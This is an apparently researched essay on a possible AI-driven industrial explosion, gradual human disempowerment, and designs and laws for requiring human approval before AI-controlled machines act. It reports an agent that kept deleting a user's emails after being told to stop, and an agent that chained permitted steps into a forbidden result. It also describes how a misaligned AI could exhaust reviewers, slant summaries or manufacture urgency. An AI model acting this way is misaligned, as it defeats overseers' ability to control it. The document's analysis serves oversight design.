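An *industrial explosion* is a proposed feedback loop in which automated factories build more robots and factories at a growing rate. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide it into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

| Stage | Who decides | Who does the physical work | Estimated growth |
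|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | AI | People | About ten times today's output, as a one-off gain |
| Robot factories | AI | Robots and other machines | Doubling in about a year at first |
| Very small-scale manufacturing | AI | Microscopic machines | Doubling in days or weeks at its fastest |

In the first stage, workers carry cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them from moment to moment. AI also improves whole factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar reach their tenfold estimate by multiplying three gains: about 2x from making ordinary workers nearly as productive as the best, 3x from running ordinary firms as well as the top ones, and 2x from office workers moving into manual jobs.

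These gains probably overlap, since top firms owe some of their lead to better workers. The last gain also looks too high for the world as a whole, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers. If the gain from better-run firms were 1.5 and the manual workforce didn't grow, output would only triple.

Small versions of this stage already exist. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for the physical jobs at a shop in San Francisco, though Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can hire people for errands. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver beer after it noticed that supplies were low.

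People in this stage still do the physical work but no longer decide what it is for. Their ability to refuse would be a weak check, because the work could be split into tasks that each look harmless, and an AI that had all the expertise could replace one worker with almost any other. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society of willing workers in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

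In the second stage, machines take over the physical work, including making more machines. Davidson and Hadshar describe a network of factories rather than a single robot that copies itself. Some machines make parts for others, until the network as a whole can make everything it contains. FANUC is a partial example because it makes its own motors, sensors, controllers and robots in heavily automated plants. But its list of factories includes no steelworks, chip plant or power station, so its machines are still far from able to reproduce themselves.

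Growth could then speed up, because products usually get cheaper to make as an industry makes more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. The one-to-five range comes from industries run by people, so it is uncertain whether robot factories would follow it.

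The third stage depends on small things being faster to build, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and can take in material more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the flies and rats as evidence that something with a brain can reproduce this fast. However, fruit flies can't build industrial equipment, and they feed on material that other organisms have already made. Nobody has built a microscopic machine that can reproduce and also make ordinary goods, so this stage is much more speculative than the other two.

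### Working out a doubling time

A factory's doubling time depends on how much it makes and how much a copy of it costs. Suppose a fully automated factory makes the kinds of equipment it consists of:

1. Building a copy, including its robots, costs $200 million.
2. The factory makes equipment worth $120 million a year, after paying for materials and energy.
3. It uses $20 million of this to replace its own worn-out machines, which leaves $100 million for growth.
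4. If the owner saves up until there is enough for a complete second factory, this takes two years.
5. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, growth compounds. The growth rate is

g = (Y − D) / K = (120 − 20) / 200 = 0.5 per year

where Y is the yearly output, D the yearly wear and K the cost of a copy. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or 0.69 / 0.5, which is about 1.4 years.

If a copy cost half as much and the cost of wear also halved, the factory would double in under eight months. If the owner sold half the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take about three and a half years. The doubling time therefore depends on the owners' choices as well as on engineering.

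Davidson and Hadshar apply the simpler calculation from step 4 to American manufacturing, which used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. Dividing the first number by the second gives about two years. (They invert the formula in their appendix but calculate the examples correctly.) They think running factories day and night under very capable AI would shorten this to a year or less. But much of what factories make is food, medicine and other goods that can't become part of a new factory. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that would have to grow.

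A calculation that covers the whole supply chain avoids this problem. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and owners reinvested everything. Physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if owners reinvested only half. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first in a series on the forum LessWrong, does essentially the same calculation, so the two are not independent evidence. Its central growth rate of 0.788 a year means doubling in about ten and a half months, assuming factories run much longer hours than they do now. At today's hours, and with robots and computing ten times as expensive as expected, doubling would take just over two years.

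The economy couldn't grow that fast straight away, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Robots also have to pay for themselves much faster than they do today. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would recover its cost in six weeks. Aitu expects its fabric-handling robot to take about 18 months. The comparison is rough, because Aitu's robot does one narrow job and probably competes with lower-paid workers, but it suggests that current robots fall far short of the one in Binder's calculation.

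### Ore, sunlight, chips and know-how

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that it would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that such forecasts assume AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. But the two sides are mostly answering different questions, because Acemoglu estimated the effect of automating a small share of tasks, while Binder assumes that machines can do all of them. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree with Binder about full automation, finding that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research. The main dispute is therefore whether full automation will happen, which can't be determined from tables of industrial purchases.

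**Raw materials.** Faster growth would use up the best ores and leave poorer ones that take more equipment to mine. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would reduce the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, because a fourfold expansion using today's methods would largely exhaust the reserves. A reader also raised gold and silver, which electronics need and which would be extremely expensive to extract from ordinary rock. Manufacturers could replace some of these materials, but each substitution takes time.

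**Energy payback.** A current solar panel takes very roughly a year to collect as much energy as its manufacture used. If all the electricity from solar panels went into making more panels, the supply could double in about eight months. If only a third did, with the rest running mines, mills and data centres, doubling would take about two years. Binder similarly estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. This limit comes from today's technology rather than physics, since duckweed, a floating plant, can double in a few days on sunlight.

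**Long supply chains.** Readers of the LessWrong series thought advanced chips might hold everything else back. Making them takes complicated machines with long delivery times, and more money may not speed this up much. The series' author replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy would need, so the chip industry could expand early to make up for delays, but conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the table's larger industries. This is a weakness of the method, because a single missing part can stop a production line, however cheap the part is.

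**Unwritten know-how.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on knowing which settings suit a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that more capable systems will learn the rest by trial and error. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But that works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which may be hard if only a few thousand engineers know how to do it.

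The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that current humanoids, with their limited sense of touch, will learn human dexterity. Binder thinks this matters less than it seems, because people with simple two-fingered hook prostheses farm and weld. His examples show that clumsy hands can do a lot under human control, but not that a robot with little sense of touch could feel for a loose connector at the back of a cabinet.

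An industrial explosion remains possible despite these objections, though together they make a first doubling within a year or two look unlikely. Faster growth would give people less time to react. But even if total output never grew, the AI would stop depending on people if machines could maintain and replace themselves without human help.

### Losing the skill to take over

People could also lose control of production gradually, without explosive growth. Once machines do most of the work in a place, owners redesign it to suit the machines. Alt and colleagues note that this has already happened in warehouses and ports. They compare it to cities built around cars, where planners are now struggling to reverse decades of development. Industrial Automation India reports that lighting, heating and walkways for people are largely unnecessary at FANUC. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lists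 removing everything that exists only for human workers as one way to make an automated economy grow faster. People would find it very hard to take over a factory built this way, because they might not be able to walk to the controls.

They might not know what to do when they got there either. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes this problem. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to step in when something goes wrong. But people keep their skills by doing routine work, and the situations the machine can't handle tend to be the hardest. The more reliable the machine, the less practice its operators get. The first operators of an automated plant may have learned the work by hand, but their successors never did. Regular practice would help, but a company that paid for it could lose business to one that didn't.

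Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Businesses, governments and cultures can normally correct one another. For example, voters can make a government restrain a company. If all of them come to rely on AI instead of people, that correction weakens everywhere at once, even if no AI system disobeys an order. Binder cites the precedent of rulers who live on oil money, who don't need their citizens' taxes and often ignore their people. Full automation could put every government in that position.

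Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. Those people would be essential to a much larger output, so they might gain power, as a few crane operators can in a busy port. But if AI could teach anyone to do the remaining work, no individual worker would have much bargaining power. The economic effect is also unclear, since Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall under full automation.

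Another reply is that societies often lose skills without losing control. Few people in rich countries could plough a field with a horse, but farmers with tractors still decide what to plant. Losing a manual skill is much more serious if people have also handed over the decisions, because they then have neither the authority nor the practical knowledge to take the work back.

People without economic importance can also keep political power. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and governments are careful not to upset them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a government's sudden wealth. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needed its citizens to staff its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army.

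## Requiring human approval before a physical action

Even when machines do most of the physical work, people can keep the final decision by making the machines wait for approval before they act. Many AI agents that write software already ask for permission before they run a command, so there is a good deal of evidence about how carefully people answer.

### Who has proposed it

Most proposals cover only serious actions. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that Shavit and colleagues recommended human approval for an AI agent's consequential or irreversible actions, partly to keep agents easy to interrupt. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends "human approval gates" and as few permissions as possible for AI agents that control devices, according to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026). Thapa and colleagues include the same gates in what they call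 *bounded deployment*, in which the operator of a grid or waterworks also restricts the AI's connections and keeps a way to reverse its actions.

These phrases don't specify who approves, what that person sees or what happens if nobody answers. Companies have had to decide these details for their products. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple yes or no, or return the action to a person, who can change it before it runs.

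An approval step is stricter than a veto because the machine must wait for a reviewer to approve the action. Under a veto, the machine goes ahead unless somebody objects, even if the reviewer has fallen asleep.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes broader measures. Companies would build AI tools that stay under "meaningful human control" instead of highly autonomous general systems, and governments would cap computing power, partly to keep AI from running too fast. Slower AI would give reviewers more time, though the cap isn't itself an approval step.

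### Five designs

| What people approve | What the reviewer sees | What enforces the decision | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command, such as "open valve 3 for 12 minutes" | Software or a switch holds every command until someone agrees | Harmless steps add up to a harmful result, or the reviewer stops reading |
| A whole plan | The goal, the main steps and the materials | Software compares each command with the plan | The plan is vague, or conditions change after approval |
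| Limits set in advance | A range, such as "up to 15 minutes of water a day" | Software or an interlock blocks anything outside the range | The machine does harm within the range |
| One request, by two people | The same request, ideally with separate evidence | The machine needs both approvals | The second person relies on the first |
| Irreversible actions only | A few requests with serious consequences | Software sorts the actions and holds the irreversible ones | The software sorts an action wrongly |

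All five depend on the third column. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow, and nothing outside the model blocked its commands.

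A reviewer who sees only one command at a time can't tell whether it completes a harmful series of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer who sees only that request could approve it. Routine laboratory steps can add up to something dangerous in the same way.

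Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from a simulated office agent. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The command, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
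| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Showing people more information clearly helped, though it roughly doubled the time each decision took. The gain from rearranging the facts could be due to chance. With each of the two screens that showed the most information, people approved 7 out of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

People seem to reject whole plans more often than single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the gap must come from users who wanted a different feature. Still, a plan gives the reviewer a purpose to judge, which a single command such as "open valve 3" does not.

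The machine's actions must stay within what the human approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. Otherwise, approval of a plan to "align the laser" would cover any script the agent wrote for the job.

**Limits set in advance.** Yan's study suggests that people are reluctant to commit to firm limits beforehand. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of those seven, while people who set four rules in advance blocked only about 40%. The second group could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose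 "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they said yes two-thirds of the time.

People sometimes welcome an action they didn't request, and nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after the random assignment had ended. But a limit that the system can ask a person for permission to exceed works like ordinary approval of each action, unlike the maximum pressure an engineer sets for a boiler, which has no "ask" option.

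In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simulated cockpit. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the computer hadn't flagged, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction from it. A second reviewer probably helps more if they have a separate source of information, such as a view of the tank rather than the same screen.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps the number of requests low, but somebody has to decide which actions belong on the list. Yan tested an AI program that sorted software tools by their consequences. When it had to block one category, it let through 14% of the tools in that category. Sorting physical actions may be harder because reversibility depends on circumstances. Switching off a freezer for a minute does no damage, but leaving it off over a weekend may destroy everything inside.

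### How carefully people check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in 1999 using a simulated flying task in which some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their other instruments contradicted it.

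Wrong suggestions from AI can mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

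In the largest recent test of human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with its agent, and at one point replaced an ordinary permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that includes the automatic check, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also knew that they weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would hardly have affected them. The figure for humans is therefore probably lower than it would be for someone guarding their own factory. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

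Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for AI-written code rose over time by about nine percentage points for each of three agents, though the code may also have improved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

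Dangerous requests would also be much rarer in a real factory than in these experiments. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures for a target object. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who has seen ten thousand safe valve openings has even less reason to expect a bad one.

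A misaligned AI could exploit weaknesses in human review. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or give them summaries that make actions look harmless. An AI that writes the description the reviewer reads has much influence over the decision. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building the reviewer's screen from a separate record of the agent's actions, which the agent can't edit.

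### Training, accountability and independent checks

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that having a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm easier to defend. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. The public would then have a say in whether the agency uses it. By that standard, a factory owner who relied on human approval would need to know what share of dangerous requests the approvers catch.

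Companies could train reviewers to guard against automation bias. In the cockpit experiment with pairs, such training made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the computer had left out. Another experiment by Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy. Airports add fake weapons to some X-ray images so that screeners keep expecting to find something and managers can measure how often they do. A control room could plant fake requests in the same way, provided that approving one triggered no physical action.

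If one reviewer caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, adding a second who caught the same share would raise the total to only about 25%, assuming their mistakes were independent.

An automatic check may help much more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, two small AI agents carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 runs containing an attack. A monitor that blocked suspicious actions without human involvement reduced this to 13, while the number of legitimate jobs completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240.

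In Anthropic's test, human review added little to the automatic check. The software missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the software also caught. The testers and the software tended to miss the same commands, so human review was least useful for the cases where the software most needed help. That might change if the software sent people only the cases it was unsure about and listed the missing evidence, as Hossain and colleagues suggest.

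Automatic checks, too, are harder with physical machinery. The monitor in that study detected 86% of multi-step violations when it had a complete record of the agent's actions, but 64% when the researchers removed part of the record. Records of machinery are nearly always partial. For example, a log may show that a valve received the command to close but not that grit held it open.

### How much there is to review

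GPT-5's protein experiment illustrates how long human review might take. Reviewing its 29,527 recipes at one minute each would take about 492 hours, or twelve working weeks. Reviewing its 480 plates at ten minutes each would take 80 hours, or two working weeks. A laboratory could fit either review into a six-month project.

A reviewer would struggle to stay attentive through so many requests. Reviewing one recipe a minute, they would pass the fiftieth request within the first hour and still have more than 29,000 left.

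The plate reviewer checks a whole plate at a time but has only about ten seconds for each new recipe, and could easily miss one dangerous recipe among sixty. But this reviewer would be more likely to spot an error that affected the whole plate, like the unit mistake that left every well with only two kinds of sugar. Either reviewer might miss a slow drift towards a forbidden product over fifty plates.

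Checking a random tenth of the recipes would take 49 hours. The sample would have a 10% chance of including any given bad recipe and, if there were ten bad recipes, about a 65% chance of including at least one. Reviewing the ingredients on the shelf would take even less time, but it would miss combinations that are more dangerous than the individual ingredients.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person for approval can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and software picks out the 50 most suspicious, including eight of the dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer who sees only those 50 and catches 17% of dangerous actions would stop one or two. A tired reviewer who sees all 1,000 and catches 5% would probably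 stop one at most.

Requests also queue. A reviewer who takes 33 seconds per decision can handle about 109 an hour. If 50 robots each send one request an hour at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about half a minute before the review begins. With 100 robots, the reviewer is busy 92% of the time and the average wait is about six minutes.

### Actions that can't wait

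Human approval can be too slow when a machine must react within seconds. A load that slips from a crane 20 metres up hits the ground in about two seconds. The quickest kind of approval in the Hossain study took people 16 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 225 metres. Waymo's driverless cars can request guidance from a remote worker about a confusing scene, but they brake without waiting for approval.

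Refusing permission or pressing stop isn't always safe either. A drone that cuts its motors in flight falls. A chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pump stops, and a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan leaves the pan wherever it was.

A way of stopping that looks sensible can still cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The driverless car struck her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is often safer than blocking traffic, but the software had not correctly determined where she was.

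Engineers have to decide in advance what each machine will do if approval doesn't arrive. A parked robot can stay parked, but a crane holding a load in the air needs somewhere safe to put it down.

Whether a person has time to approve a physical action depends on how long the decision can wait, which may have little to do with how fast the movement is. Handing a parcel to a courier takes a moment, but the decision to send it could usually wait until the next working day.

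| How long the decision can wait | People can undo the result | People can't undo the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Changing a greenhouse's temperature schedule. Checks afterwards are usually enough | Shipping a biological sample or demolishing a wall. Approve each one |
| Minutes | Taking a power line out of service. Approve it if trained staff are on duty | Releasing water from a dam during a flood. Approve it, using a plan that staff have rehearsed |
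| Seconds or less | Adjusting a robot's grip or a power station's output. Set limits in advance | Braking, or holding a slipping load. Use interlocks, and approve the job before it starts |

Approval is most useful when the harm would be permanent and nobody has to hurry (the top right of the table). Many of the actions that would matter most in a loss of control are of this kind, such as connecting an isolated network, shipping dangerous material or building a factory. An AI system could try to make such an action urgent by creating an emergency or waiting for one.

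### Limits and interlocks for fast actions

For actions in the bottom row, people have to decide beforehand and let equipment enforce the decision. A crane's load limiter, which is a type of interlock, measures the weight on the hook and how far out the arm reaches, and multiplies them. If the crane can safely take 60 tonne-metres, it can hold a 5-tonne beam at 10 metres, which comes to 50 tonne-metres. At 15 metres the beam would come to 75, so the limiter cuts off the movement, within a fraction of a second, before the beam gets there.

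But the limiter measures only weight and distance. It would let the crane lower the same beam onto an occupied tent, or help build something nobody had authorised, as long as each lift stayed within its limits. The ISO standards for robots have the same gap.

A more ambitious proposal adds a separate check between the AI's choice of action and the motor. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on such checks, lists what the proposed check should confirm before a machine moves: that the machine's picture of the world is valid, that the action is possible and within its constraints, that a fallback is ready, and that people can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. The review's main concern is a machine that acts confidently on a false picture, as Cruise's car did. A check that used the same cameras and software would probably accept the same false picture.

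People also bypass interlocks that get in their way, much as programmers turn off permission requests. In 2006, Germany's accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed over a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines. People leave interlocks in place longer when they can still do the job easily with them.

The designs work best together. A site manager could approve the lifting plan in the morning, software could keep the crane inside its part of the site, and the load limiter could stop an overload within a fraction of a second. The manager would then review one plan carefully instead of making several hundred trivial decisions.

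### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or similar control. They should be able to stay aware of automation bias.

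Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, such as opening a sluice gate. Its two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera, where two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on AI providers without properly addressing the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A warning in the manual does little to help someone who has 400 requests to review. The law's effect will also depend heavily on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Regulators would need an experiment to find out whether staff press a stop button in time, because a checklist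 can only confirm that the button exists.

For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Cloud laboratories aren't on this list. In examples based on draft guidelines, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes an AI system that adjusts traffic lights. It excludes systems that forecast electricity demand or warn a control room about a coming outage, and a robot that only patrols a heating plant.

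Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns is covered, but one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not. Systems that forecast grid imbalances for 15-minute periods are also excluded, although the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability. Excluding advisory systems leaves a larger gap than it appears to, because people readily follow a computer's advice.

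The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, changed the scope and the dates. It clarifies that AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance doesn't perform a safety function. But a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. An AI system that chose which power stations ran could therefore well be high-risk, even if its maker sold it as a way to save money.

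| What the rules cover | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components in infrastructure, and other listed uses | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same model, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards.

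Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to robots and other machinery, to avoid overlapping rules. The regulation instead requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes human oversight.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires machines whose behaviour evolves by itself to stay within a defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct these machines at all times, and a supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. European machinery law thus relies mainly on limits authorised in advance and the ability to intervene.

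### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China appears to have a general law that requires human approval before AI-controlled machinery acts. The US guidance on infrastructure is voluntary. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean approving a mission rather than each shot. A Chinese government committee issued ethical norms in 2021 that call for people to be able to suspend an AI system at any time, but the norms aren't binding.

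The United States and China came closest to requiring strict human approval in the case of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This is a political statement with no way to verify compliance. But human approval is best suited to decisions like this one, which are rare, irreversible and catastrophic if wrong.

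### Delay and competition

Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for when the possible loss is large. A review is worthwhile if

p × c × L > C

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of the review. Take a one-minute review that costs $1 and catches 13.6% of harmful actions. If a harmful action would cost $1 million, the review pays for itself when more than about one action in 136,000 is harmful. If it would cost only $100, more than one in 14 would have to be. This leaves out delay and fatigue, which both count against reviewing small things.

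Waiting for approval can easily be a bigger drawback than the time the reviewer spends. If a laboratory runs around the clock and its only approver works from nine to five on weekdays, a request that arrives at a random moment waits 15 hours on average. GPT-5's plates took about 20 hours to develop, so approving each plate separately could have made the work take three-quarters longer.

Competition adds to the pressure to drop approval steps. Among business customers who adopted Anthropic's automatic check, users completed about 25% more code changes, although the keenest adopters may have been more productive anyway. Many users hadn't waited for an official alternative to permission requests, and had turned them off entirely at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions. A factory owner whose rivals had dropped their approval steps would be tempted to do the same, with more money at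 stake.

A law that binds every competitor removes some of that pressure, at least within one market. But lawmakers also feel it, and the EU listed rising implementation costs and late technical standards among its reasons for postponing its rules on high-risk AI. Anthropic has made automatic checking the default for most of its customers but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

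Approval is easiest to defend where it delays work least. If someone had approved the ingredients and the aim at the start of each of GPT-5's six rounds, and each approval had taken the average 15 hours, the project would have finished less than four days later.
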